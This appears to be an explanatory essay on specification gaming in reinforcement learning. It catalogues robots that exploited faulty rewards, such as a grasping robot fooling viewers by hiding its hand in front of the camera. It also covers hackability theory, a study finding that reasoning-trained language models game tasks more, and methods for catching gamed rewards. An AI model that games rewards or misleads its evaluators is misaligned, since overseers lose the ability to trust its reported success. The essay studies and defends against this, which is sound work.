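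Those predictions can go badly wrong if people stop comparing clips too early. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues used only clips from the beginning of training. As the policy improved, it reached situations that those clips didn't cover. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part sometimes led to behaviour that the researchers call bizarre. In Pong, for example, an agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally over and over. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns, but this helps only if people notice what is wrong.

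### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The robot was presumably simulated, since the post mentions tests only in simulated robotics and video games.

The reward model may have been working as intended. In a flat video, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. If viewers can't tell a real grasp from a false one, they choose each about half the time, and the model fits their choices best by predicting the same reward for both. A real grasp requires closing the fingers around the object as well as putting the hand in the right place, so the algorithm is likely to find the false grasp first, as with the flipped Lego brick.

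More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake. Giving the reward model the exact positions of the hand and object wouldn't have helped either, because it would still have been trained to match the choices of people who saw only the video.

The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help viewers judge depth. OpenAI writes that this addressed the problem, but gives no figures. A second camera at right angles to the first would probably have worked too, since it would have shown the gap between hand and object. Longer clips might also have helped, because an object that stays on the table when the hand moves away has not been grasped.

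A robot can learn such a policy, which the post describes as tricking the evaluators, without intending to deceive anyone. Its hand may drift in front of the object by chance. If viewers prefer those clips, the model predicts a higher reward for that position, and the algorithm reinforces the movement.

### A success probability of 1.0

For some tasks, such as setting a table, a photograph can show what the designer wants. The designer can collect images of the task finished and unfinished, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier estimates the probability that each new image shows success, and the robot receives this probability as its reward.

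Singh describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm moved "in a peculiar way" and the success probability rose to 1.0, although the robot hadn't completed the task. He explains that the negative examples, which were images of the unfinished task, included nothing like this movement.

A simple example shows how such a movement can score even higher than a real success. Suppose the arm is 0.8 metres along the table in the successful images, because it has followed the object to the marker, and at 0.4 metres or less in the others. The classifier can separate the two sets by the arm's position alone and ignore the object. Say it learns the probability

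p = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.6)))

where x is the arm's position in metres. A real success at 0.8 metres then scores 0.88. If the arm leaves the object behind and stretches out to 1.2 metres, it scores 0.998.

The designer could add images of a stretched arm to the negative examples, but the algorithm might then find another gap. Singh points out that ruling out every gap in advance would require negative examples from every part of the space that the robot could visit.

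*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) uses only examples of success from the user and takes the negative examples from the robot's own behaviour. The method alternates between training the policy on the current classifier and retraining the classifier to separate the user's examples from the policy's latest behaviour. If the arm finds an odd movement that scores 1.0, images of that movement become negative examples and its score drops.

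The robot's real successes become negative examples too, but they still earn the highest reward. Because they look like the user's examples, a classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples can do no better than give them a probability of around 0.5. The probability for an odd movement that appears only among the negative examples falls towards 0.

The paper compares this method, which updates the classifier, in simulation with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from a robot moving at random. In one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. One objective was to be at the goal at every step, and the other was to reach it at least once. With the fixed classifier, the robot finished on average 2.71 metres from the goal under the first objective and 3.93 metres under the second, which is farther away than it started. With the updated classifier,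 it finished about 0.6 metres away under both. These results don't show how much of the failure came from the robot exploiting the classifier, because a classifier can also fail by giving too little guidance.

The updated classifier needed between 500 and 10,000 examples of success, depending on the task. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), the paper behind Singh's post, reduces this to about 80 images by also having the user label some of the robot's recorded images during training. The program picks the images with the highest success probability, and the user labels each as a success or a failure.

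These are good images to check, because the robot can exploit the classifier only where the probability is too high. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This can find cases where the models are uncertain, but it could miss a loophole that all of them score too highly. On some of their tasks, it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

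On a physical arm, the method in which the user answers questions succeeded in every test on three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf. A classifier with fixed negative examples never succeeded. Training with questions took one to four hours and 25 to 75 answers from the user.

For the cloth, the researchers also tried a hand-written reward based on the distance between the gripper and a goal position. The gripper moved to the goal in a straight line, which doesn't drape a cloth over a box. This reward didn't measure the cloth, whereas the learned reward used images that showed it.

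Asking the user questions corrects the classifier's mistakes, but the user can still answer wrongly. Someone who sees a single picture of a hand in front of an object might label it a successful grasp.

### Reward code from a language model

Language models can also write reward functions. The model receives a description of the task and simulator and returns ordinary code, which can have any of the faults of human-written code. Eureka, a system from 2023, uses a language model to write several candidate rewards and trains a policy on each. It then gives the model statistics on each part of the reward, which the model uses to revise the best candidate.

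In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested Eureka on a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target instead.

With the human-written reward that came with the task, the humanoid gets to the box but doesn't complete the delivery, according to the paper's text. A figure caption instead describes it as succeeding, but by kicking or throwing. The text fits the results better, since human-written rewards succeeded only 8 percent of the time across the four humanoid tasks.

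A throw counts as a success because the simulator checks only whether the box ends up close enough to the target. Eureka's language model was given an instruction that specified contact, but it received only numbers as feedback when it revised the reward. Lee and colleagues point out that these numbers can look the same for very different behaviours.

Their Reward Design Agent adds feedback from a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5 and works as follows on the humanoid tasks:

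1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, seven in the case of the package.
2. It writes eight candidate reward functions, each with a part for every subtask.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate for ten million steps.
4. GPT-5 looks at images from three runs of each policy. It scores each subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score.
5. The program keeps the candidate with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward code for the next round.

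The search runs for five rounds. In one example, the humanoid leaned against the box and pushed it with its torso. GPT-5 gave a score of 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the box, and its explanation was that the reward for moving the box outweighed the one for hand contact. The revised code multiplies the reward for moving the box by a contact score, the lower of the two hands' scores. If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0.1, the robot gets only a tenth of the reward for moving the box. Floreano and Mondada used multiplication in the same way to stop their robot from scoring by spinning.

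The new code may leave another loophole. It calculates contact from each hand's position relative to the middle of the box's rear face. By the paper's formula, a hand 10 centimetres behind that point scores about 0.6 without touching anything. In principle, the humanoid could hold both hands there and push the box with its legs. Lee and colleagues don't report that this happened, and GPT-5 might detect it in the next round.

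They tested the system on these four humanoid tasks and 12 tabletop tasks with a robot arm. Success below is the share of runs that met the simulator's test for completing the task. Alignment measures how well videos of the robot matched the instruction, with 1 as the best score.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
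| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The two automated systems, the Reward Design Agent and Eureka, did about equally well on the tabletop tasks. On the humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent followed the instructions much more closely but completed the tasks slightly less often.

Success and alignment differed most on the package task. In an early round, the Reward Design Agent's policy delivered the package every time, but its alignment was only 0.30 because it pushed with its torso. Its alignment later rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

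Eureka's success rate averaged 0.50 over the package task and a tabletop task of plugging in a charger. It didn't solve the charger task, so it must have delivered the package nearly every time. Failed deliveries therefore probably don't explain its low alignment, which makes the thrown package a fairly clear case of specification gaming.

Lee and colleagues also added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time on these two tasks. The visual analysis made the biggest difference, raising alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. This is good evidence that images help, though it comes from only two tasks with three training runs each.

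The alignment scores are less certain because they come from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rather than from people. The researchers chose a different model from the one that guides the search to reduce bias, but two models from the same company may overlook the same things. One reported score is also lower than the scale described in the paper allows. GPT-4.1 rates each video from 1 to 5 and the researchers divide by 5, so the minimum is 0.2, yet the paper reports an alignment of 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task.

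The search selects rewards by GPT-5's scores, so it could also favour behaviour that only looks right to GPT-5. It chooses among about 40 policies per humanoid task, and a policy that looks better in the images than it is has an advantage. But each policy trains on the reward code and not directly on GPT-5's scores, so the pressure to exploit GPT-5's mistakes is much weaker than the pressure on OpenAI's grasping robot to exploit its viewers' mistakes.

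This indirect approach takes a lot of computing because every candidate needs its own training run. A full search for one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 hours of graphics processor time. The approach also doesn't remove conflicts between the parts of a reward. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it at the basket, much as the Lego arm kept holding its brick instead of stacking it.

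Other systems use a model's judgement as part of the reward. Lee and colleagues cite *GROVE* (2025), which adds a reward from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. They object that such a score can reveal a mismatch with the instruction without showing how to correct the reward code. Rewarding a high CLIP score also gives the learning algorithm a direct incentive to find images that CLIP overrates, just as the arm found images that Singh's classifier overrated.

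## What the cases have in common and what they prove

Most of these rewards would have worked if the robot had behaved roughly as its designer expected. If a Khepera drives straight, faster wheels mean faster travel. If a Lego brick stays upright, its underside can rise only when something lifts it. But the rewards didn't require the robot to drive straight or the brick to stay upright.

The pattern is as follows:

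1. On the behaviour the designer had in mind, a higher reward meant a better result.
2. The algorithm could also produce behaviour that the designer hadn't thought of.
3. Some of that behaviour scored higher than the intended behaviour, or it scored fairly well and was easier to find.

| Robot | Wanted | Rewarded | What it did | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent | Reach the goal | Arriving, with a penalty per step forward | Turned on the spot | Simulated |
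| Khepera (first fitness function) | Drive around without hitting walls | Wheel speed, distance from walls | Drove in circles | Physical |
| Inspection robot | Find a view of a target | Seeing the target, progress, facing it | Turned back and forth in place | Simulated |
| Bicycle | Ride to a goal | Moving towards the goal | Circled around the start | Simulated |
| Soccer robot | Play soccer | Extra reward for touching the ball | Vibrated beside the ball | Unclear |
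| Lego track robot | Follow a track round its bends | Staying on the track | Reversed along a straight | Physical |
| Photo-finding agent | Stop where a photo was taken | Stopping there, progress, turning the right way nearby | Kept entering and leaving the goal area | Simulated |
| Four-legged robot | Walk or trot | Matching a commanded speed | Vibrated its legs | Simulated |
| Two-legged walker | Walk | Matching a commanded speed | Dragged its torso | Simulated |
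| Stacking arm | Stack two bricks | Height of one brick's underside, among other things | Flipped the brick | Simulated |
| Pushing arm | Push a block across a table | Block close to the target | Moved the table | Simulated |
| Roomba | Drive without bumping into things | Speed, with a penalty for bumper contacts | Drove backwards | Physical |
| Pancake robot | Handle a pancake without dropping it | Time before the pancake landed | Threw it high | Simulated |
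| Minitaur | Carry a ball on its back | Probably progress until the ball hit the ground | Wedged the ball in a leg joint | Simulated |
| Sims's runners | Travel fast | Speed | Grew tall and fell over | Simulated |
| Krčah's jumpers | Jump | Height of the block that started lowest | Flipped over on a long pole | Simulated |
| Sims's jumpers | Jump | Jumping | Knocked body parts together to trigger a collision error | Simulated |
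| Ha's walker | Walk across rough ground | Getting to the end of the course | Grew long legs and fell forward | Simulated |
| Soft robots | Crawl or walk | Distance travelled | Vibrated across the floor | Simulated |
| Sims's swimmers | Swim | Swimming speed | Twitched small body parts | Simulated |
| Half Cheetah | Run | Forward speed | Cartwheeled | Simulated |
| Racing robot | Drive well on a track | Throttle | Swung its steering from side to side | Trained in simulation, zigzagged on hardware |
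| Arm with disabled gripper | Move a box, probably without grasping it | Moving the box to many places | Forced the gripper open and grasped the box | Simulated |
| Grasping robot | Grasp an object | Predicted human judgement | Put its hand in front of the camera | Probably simulated |
| Classifier-trained arm | Push an object onto a marker | Estimated probability of success | Made an odd movement without finishing the task | Unclear |
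| Humanoid | Push a package while touching it | Code from a language model | Threw the package | Simulated |

Two of the cases don't fit the pattern well. The inspection robot got only about a third of the reward it could have got by doing its job, so its algorithm was at fault as well as its reward. The arm with the disabled gripper may have solved its task rather than gamed it.

A robot can game a reward only where the reward and the task disagree, and in these cases they disagree outside the behaviour the designer had pictured. A designer who checks the reward only against imagined runs will therefore find nothing wrong with it. The cases also show that ordinary search methods do reach such behaviour, some of them on the modest computers of the 1990s.

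### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn the idea of disagreement into a definition. Take two reward functions for the same environment, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average returns of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Changing from policy π to policy π′ raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. If no change of policy does this, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

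Gajcin and colleagues trained an agent on a grid. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Travelling to the goal returns −7 under the reward they wrote and 1 under the true reward, while turning on the spot returns 0 under both. Switching from travelling to turning therefore raises the written return by 7 and lowers the true return by 1, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

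The pair stays hackable even if the designer raises the goal reward to 10. The direct trip now returns 2, so a good algorithm will choose it over turning. But an agent that wanders and takes 12 steps forward before it arrives gets 10 − 12 = −2, less than the 0 for turning. The written reward therefore still ranks an agent that never arrives above one that arrives slowly. This may do no harm in practice, because the direct trip beats both, but the definition covers any two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order.

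A designer can almost never meet this strict standard if the policies may include random choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward gives every policy the same return or the two rewards rank all policies identically. Their abstract mentions only a constant reward, but the theorem also allows identical rankings. Potential-based shaping, done correctly, produces identical rankings because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

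The proof depends on the return being linear. Let F(s, a) be the number of times a policy takes action a in state s, on average and with later visits discounted. The return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each visit count is multiplied by a fixed reward, and the results are added up. So if a robot tosses a coin at the start of each run to decide which of two policies to follow, its average return lies exactly halfway between theirs.

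Suppose no change of policy can raise one of two rewards while lowering the other. Some policy must then be best under both rewards, and some policy must be worst under both. We can rescale each reward so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Now suppose another policy scores 0.3 under one reward and 0.7 under the other. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the best and worst policies averages 0.5 under both. Switching to the coin toss would raise the first score and lower the second, which contradicts the assumption. So every policy must score the same under both rewards, which means they rank all policies identically.

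The coin toss requires the robot to remember the result for the whole run. For robots whose choice depends only on the current state, Skalse and colleagues use a geometric version of the argument. Slightly changing the probabilities of a robot's actions can shift its visit counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards increase in the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are close to optimal, or only those nearly free of randomness, doesn't help because both restrictions still allow such shifts.

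The result changes if there are only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies with at least two different patterns of visits, there is a second, non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently without ever contradicting the first. For example, it can rank two policies as equal where the first ranks one higher.

The grid shows the difference that randomness makes. Suppose the designer charges 1 for every action, including turns, with a limit of 100 steps and a fixed starting square. Without random choices, a policy that reaches the goal returns at least −99, and one that doesn't returns −100. So the written reward never prefers failure to success, and the pair is unhackable. Now allow randomness, and compare two agents:

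- One tosses a coin at the start. It either takes the direct trip, which returns −8, or turns until time runs out. Its average is −54, and it arrives half the time.
- The other wanders but always arrives on its 80th action, for a return of −79.

The written reward prefers the agent that fails half the time.

Skalse and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the robot gets 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it can never raise its score by switching to a set of rooms that the owner values less. If only the attic earns a point, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. As a rule of thumb, the omitted parts of a task must together matter no more than any single part that the reward includes.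 This again assumes that the robot picks a definite set of rooms. Under the two-room reward, a robot that cleans the attic half the time scores higher than one that always cleans the kitchen, although the owner prefers the kitchen robot.

This theory helps explain why so many faulty rewards looked correct. A designer checks a new reward against a few imagined policies, and the reward can rank all of those correctly but still rank others wrongly. The learning algorithm then searches a far larger set of policies, where the reward is almost certain to rank some differently than the designer would.

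But the theorem covers far more than the failures that worry designers. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable pair is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a pair can also count as hackable because of excellent behaviour that scores badly under the written reward, even though an algorithm is unlikely to find such behaviour. They make an exception for cases where the excellent behaviour is simple. An agent might show it early in training and lead the designer to trust the reward, then abandon it as its written score improves.

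### When maximising a proxy does damage

A designer may not mind a few disagreements between policies if the best-scoring one is still good. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) asks when maximising a proxy, a simplified stand-in for what someone values, makes things worse. Neth starts from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy ignores some features of the world that matter.

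In Neth's main example, the true value is x + y and the proxy is x. Increasing either uses up resources, so the two are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither below zero. Neth calls the features happiness and beauty, but x could also be how much floor a robot cleans on one charge, and y how carefully it moves around the furniture. Maximising x raises it to about 4.25 and lowers y to 0, so the true value ends at about 4.25. That is a drop from 6 if both features started at 3, but a slight rise from 4 if both started at 2.

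In this model, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value, because lowering it frees resources for the features the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that under a plausible condition this eventually does harm. Neth objects that their proof works only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. In the example, y can't go below 0, which limits the damage.

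An untrained robot does nothing useful, so gaming its reward seldom leaves it worse at the task than before training. Usually, it only does worse than the designer expected. The photo-finding agent was an exception because it was already fairly good at its task when it began to exploit its reward.

This model describes robots that focus too much on one part of a task and neglect the rest, which is a common worry with rewards for speed. Few of the robot cases match it exactly. The grid agent, for example, gave up travelling altogether because the trip would have reduced its total reward, whereas a robot that fit the model would have travelled more and taken less care.

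### Whether stronger optimisers game more

A better algorithm can make specification gaming more or less likely, depending on why the robot games its reward. If the unintended behaviour has the highest return, a better algorithm should find it more reliably. If the intended behaviour has a higher return but is harder to find, a better algorithm should learn the intended behaviour instead.

Better learning appears to have led to some of these exploits and would probably have ended others. The photo-finding agent discovered its loophole with a large pretrained network but apparently not with a smaller one. Half Cheetah began to cartwheel only once its algorithm had better settings. The inspection robot and the stacking arm would probably have abandoned their tricks if they had learned better, because doing the task earned more reward.

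In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote faulty rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, epidemic response, blood sugar control in diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then varied how capable the agents were, for example by changing network size or training length.

In one traffic task, an agent drives a car that needs to merge onto a highway. The researchers wanted short journey times but rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks merged, but agents with larger ones stopped their car because merging would have slowed down the many cars already on the highway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because one car was stuck.

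Skalse and colleagues report that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found reward hacking in five of their nine settings. Pan's team made these rewards faulty on purpose, so the result doesn't estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. It does show that a known fault doesn't always lead to gaming, at least with the agents of the time. In some experiments, the written and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the written one kept rising. A designer who stopped testing before that point would have had little warning.

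More recent evidence comes from language models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tasks that a model can game, such as one where it can meet a sales quota only by logging an invalid sale. They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and all four gamed the tasks more often after training, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on the others. Some of this may just reflect skill, because before training the models struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to game them. The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded.

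Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one task. The kind of reward also matters, though not in a consistent direction. Coding agents in *FLARE* (2026) did better on all four benchmarks with dense rewards than with pass-or-fail rewards alone. *ACE-SQL* (2026), which is about writing database queries, found that a dense reward did worse than a sparse one, possibly because of reward hacking. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

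Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that stronger optimisation exposes loopholes that weaker optimisation does not. They don't show that gaming increases steadily with capability, and the evidence for robots is limited. The photo-finding agents that were compared, for instance, differed in both network size and pretraining.

### Objections to the list as evidence

The most obvious weakness of Krakovna's list is that it doesn't show how many projects the cases came from, so we can't use it to estimate how common specification gaming is. People submit cases because they are striking, and nobody submits the rewards that worked. The 60 or so entries of April 2020 could have come from 600 projects, which would mean one in ten had a problem, or from 60,000, which would mean one in a thousand did.

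The list could make reward failures look more or less common than they are. Researchers who notice a spinning robot and quickly fix the reward may never write it down. Popov and colleagues mention their flipped brick only in passing, in a paper about something else. Some loopholes also go unnoticed, as Yadav and colleagues suspect happened with the reward they took over. So the list can't establish whether most rewards fail or only a few do, but it can show that a reasonable-looking reward doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, because one good counterexample is enough to show that.

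The Roomba, the moved table and the soccer robot are weak counterexamples because the evidence for them is thin. The pattern holds without them, because researchers reported the Khepera, bicycle and photo-finding agent cases from their own work. Thin evidence would be more of a problem for a claim that gaming is common on physical robots, since only three of the 26 robots in the table clearly learned their trick on real hardware, and one of those is the Roomba.

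A more serious objection is that these are ordinary bugs. Designers make mistakes in every kind of program, notice them during testing and fix them. Most fixes in the robot cases were small, such as an extra factor in the Khepera's fitness function or a penalty on the racing robot's steering. Some faults were plainly bugs, like the collision error that threw Sims's creatures into the air. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that reward hacking with learned rewards had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care.

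Krakovna replies that any one loophole looks easy to close, and often obvious in hindsight, but that fifty of them don't. In her view, fixing each loophole after someone has found it doesn't scale. This is a good reply to someone who expects to foresee every loophole, but a weaker one to someone who expects to find loopholes by testing, because the fifty cases come from many projects and each team had to fix only its own. The list gives little information about how much work those fixes took.

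A better reason to treat gamed rewards differently from other bugs is that they raise the developer's own measure of performance, so the measure doesn't help to find them as it does with most bugs. The photo-finding agent's training reward rose sharply just as its success rate dropped, and anyone watching only the reward would have thought that training was going well. To catch the problem, someone has to look at the behaviour itself or measure success separately. That is usually easy for a robot on a table, which is probably why developers caught and fixed so many of these problems. It was harder with the hand in front of the camera, because the people judging the robot saw the same misleading picture.

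The last objection is that saying an agent "exploits" its reward may suggest that it wants reward and looks for ways to get it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training doesn't normally make an agent want reward. He has in mind methods that adjust a policy directly, in which reward strengthens whatever led up to it. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its tendency to recognise trash, pick it up and drop it in. This process doesn't have to make the robot care about the reward, or about the button that a person presses to give it.

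Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning rewards from comparisons, disagreed in the comments. He argued that if a system understands the world well enough, it will tend to get more reward by aiming for reward than by trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favour aiming for reward. Others replied that such a system might adopt the task as its goal first and then avoid experiences that would change its goals. Lukas Finnveden doubted that this would help if the reward always differs slightly from the task, because aiming for reward would then nearly always get slightly more of it.

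That debate is about systems that can understand their own training, which none of the robots in the table could. The Khepera's behaviour exploited the fitness function, but its network had no access to that function or to the resulting score, which only the evolutionary algorithm used. The network also had no capacity to want a high score.

Turner's argument applies less directly to some of the other cases. The programs that control the grid agent and Half Cheetah do maximise an estimate of reward, in that they calculate it for each option and choose the option with the highest estimate. But neither has a plan to get reward outside the task, such as by changing the code that computes it.

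In a 2025 follow-up, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes specification gaming from what he calls reward optimisation, which means seeking the reward signal for its own sake. He classes nearly all the observed cases as specification gaming. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a language model already has a concept of reward when its reinforcement learning begins. One reader replied that the distinction matters little in practice unless the system gets a chance to overwrite its reward.

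For a robot designer, that reader is probably right, because a robot that turns on the spot needs a better reward whatever is happening in its network. The distinction matters more to anyone using these robots to predict what a much more capable system would do. The cases show that search finds unwanted behaviour that scores well, but a robot that spins because its reward doesn't penalise turning gives no evidence that a smarter one would try to seize control of its reward.

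## Finding and repairing a gamed reward

Designers usually find flaws in a reward by training a robot on it, watching what the robot does and adjusting the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected researchers' accounts of how they designed the rewards in eight publications on self-driving cars. All eight teams had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

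*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) reports two problems with designing rewards by trial and error. Designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that the reward works less well with other algorithms or settings. Experts also tend to judge the reward for one action at a time, whereas the algorithm maximises the total. For example, rewarding the bicycle for each step towards the goal looks sensible until the rewards are added up over a full lap, which shows that the bicycle gains by riding in circles.

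Outsiders can seldom calculate whether a published robot would get a higher return from spinning or crashing than from doing its task. They need the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Only one of the ten papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely gave all four.

### Before training: score some bad behaviour

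A designer can catch some faults before training by writing short scripts that make the robot misbehave, then comparing each script's return with the return for completing the task. The scripts should at least cover standing still, spinning, circling and ending the episode early.

Take a delivery robot that carries a parcel on an open tray to a door 40 metres away. This robot and all its numbers, here and later in the section, are invented. It covers up to 1 metre per step, and a careful trip takes 50 steps because the robot slows down for corners. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. The designer's first reward has four parts:

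- 20 for reaching the door
- 1 for each metre closer to the door, with no deduction for moving away
- −0.2 per step
- −10 for a collision, which ends the episode

The designer scores five scripts without discounting, first under this reward and then under one that also deducts 1 for each metre away from the door.

| Scripted behaviour (invented) | First reward | With the deduction |
|---|---|---|
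| Careful delivery in 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Standing still or spinning for 200 steps | −40 | −40 |
| Driving in circles 20 metres round | 24 | −40 |
| Going 1 metre forward and 1 metre back | 60 | −40 |
| Hitting a wall after 5 metres | −6 | −6 |

Going back and forth scores more than making the delivery, so the designer has found the same loophole as in the bicycle case without training anything. The deduction closes that loophole, but crashing scores better than standing still under both rewards. Crashing isn't necessarily the best policy, though a robot that hasn't yet learned to travel may learn to crash first.

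The scripts should use the same discount as the algorithm. With γ = 0.99, the delivery earns about 35 under the first reward and going back and forth earns about 26, so the loophole would no longer score higher.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a metric. A person states preferences between sets of behaviour, and the metric measures how well these match the preferences implied by the reward. The result can mislead the designer if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants.

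Scripting the completed task also shows whether the robot can do it at all. Frizza (2026), in *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, describes a simulated arm that hovered near a cube and never picked it up, as if it were collecting a reward for being close. Frizza added a reward for closing the gripper and adjusted the other terms and their weights, but none of this solved the problem. When he operated the model by hand, he couldn't get the gripper to hold the cube either, because the simulated fingers sank into it and had too little friction. After he repaired the contacts and made the motors less stiff, the arm learned best with the original reward.

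### During training: log success separately

The designer should also log a measure of success that the reward doesn't use. For the delivery robot, the simulator can record whether the parcel is still on the tray at the door. Suppose that halfway through training the average return is 48 and the robot delivers 90 percent of its parcels. By the end, the return has risen to 51 but deliveries have fallen to 20 percent.

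The designer then watches the ten highest-scoring episodes and sees the parcel slide off at the first corner. The reward has no term for the parcel, so a robot that takes the corners at full speed finishes in 42 steps and scores 51.6, slightly more than a careful delivery. If the designer gives the 20 points only when the parcel is on the tray, the same trip scores 31.6.

It makes sense to watch the highest-scoring episodes rather than typical ones because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. A trick may appear in those episodes well before it becomes common.

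A program can also flag scores that are too high for a genuine delivery. The robot needs at least 40 steps to reach the door, so a genuine delivery can't score more than 52. This check would have flagged going back and forth under the first reward, which scored 60, but not the reckless trip.

The success measure has to use different information from the reward. When the hand was in front of the camera, a success measure based on the same video would probably have been wrong in the same way as the reward.

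### After training: change the conditions

Suppose the repaired robot delivers 95 of 100 parcels in the building where it trained, but only 30 of 100 in a second building. If the average return also drops, say from 48 to 2, the reward still distinguishes good runs from bad ones, and the robot has learned behavior that works only in the first building. If the return stays near 45, the robot is gaming the reward.

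An easier test environment sometimes reveals more about a reward than the hardest one. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks the next environment in which a designer should test and revise a reward. With a simulated designer, it led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. One useful environment was a rather empty road with two other vehicles, where the self-driving car crashed.

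The last test is on the real robot. If it delivers only 9 of 20 parcels, rerunning the policy in simulation with half the time step can show whether the policy relied on errors in the simulated physics, as with the four-legged robot that vibrated its legs. If it didn't, the problem may be in the real sensors, motors or floor.

Before repairing the reward, the designer should apply the test for failed learning and check whether the bad behaviour has a higher return than completing the task does.

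### Adding a penalty

The easiest repair is to penalise the unwanted behaviour, which takes one more line of code. This worked for the inspection robot that kept turning until time ran out.

A penalty can also change how other behaviours rank. Suppose the delivery robot drives too close to walls, so the designer deducts 2 for every step within half a metre of one. In narrow corridors, a careful delivery spends 30 steps that close, and its score falls from 50 to −10. Crashing after 5 metres involves only one such step and scores −8, so the robot now does better by crashing. With a penalty of 0.5, the delivery would score 35 and the crash −6.5. The designer therefore has to run all the scripts again after each change to the reward.

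A penalty can also be too weak in the range where the unwanted behaviour occurs. Frizza's arm shook constantly, although its reward already penalised joints that moved faster than 0.5 radians per second. He lowered this threshold to zero, which reduced the shaking but didn't stop it. The penalty grew with the square of the speed, so a joint moving at 0.1 radians per second was penalised only a hundredth as much as one moving at 1. Making the motors less stiff worked better.

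### Rewarding only the highest moment

If a robot collects reward by repeating a mediocre behavior, the designer can reward only the best moment of each episode. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, did this in a simulated factory where a mobile robot had to deliver parts without hitting anyone. The learning agent was a simulated worker that had to find ways of walking that led the robot to collide with it.

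The worker received a reward of between 100 and 200 for colliding with the robot, depending on both their speeds. While the robot was moving, the worker also received e^(−d) per step, where d is the distance between them in metres. This small reward was supposed to guide the worker towards dangerous situations.

In two of the three set-ups, the robot had a laser scanner that made it stop when someone came within 1.25 or 2 metres. The worker learned to step in front of the robot to trigger an emergency stop, step back so that it restarted, and repeat this until the 30-second limit. In some runs, this stalled the simulation.

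The worker may also have failed to learn a behaviour that earned more. At 1.25 metres, it earned about 0.29 per step, so it needed about 350 steps to match the smallest reward for a collision. Colliding would have earned more unless the simulation gave rewards at least twelve times a second.

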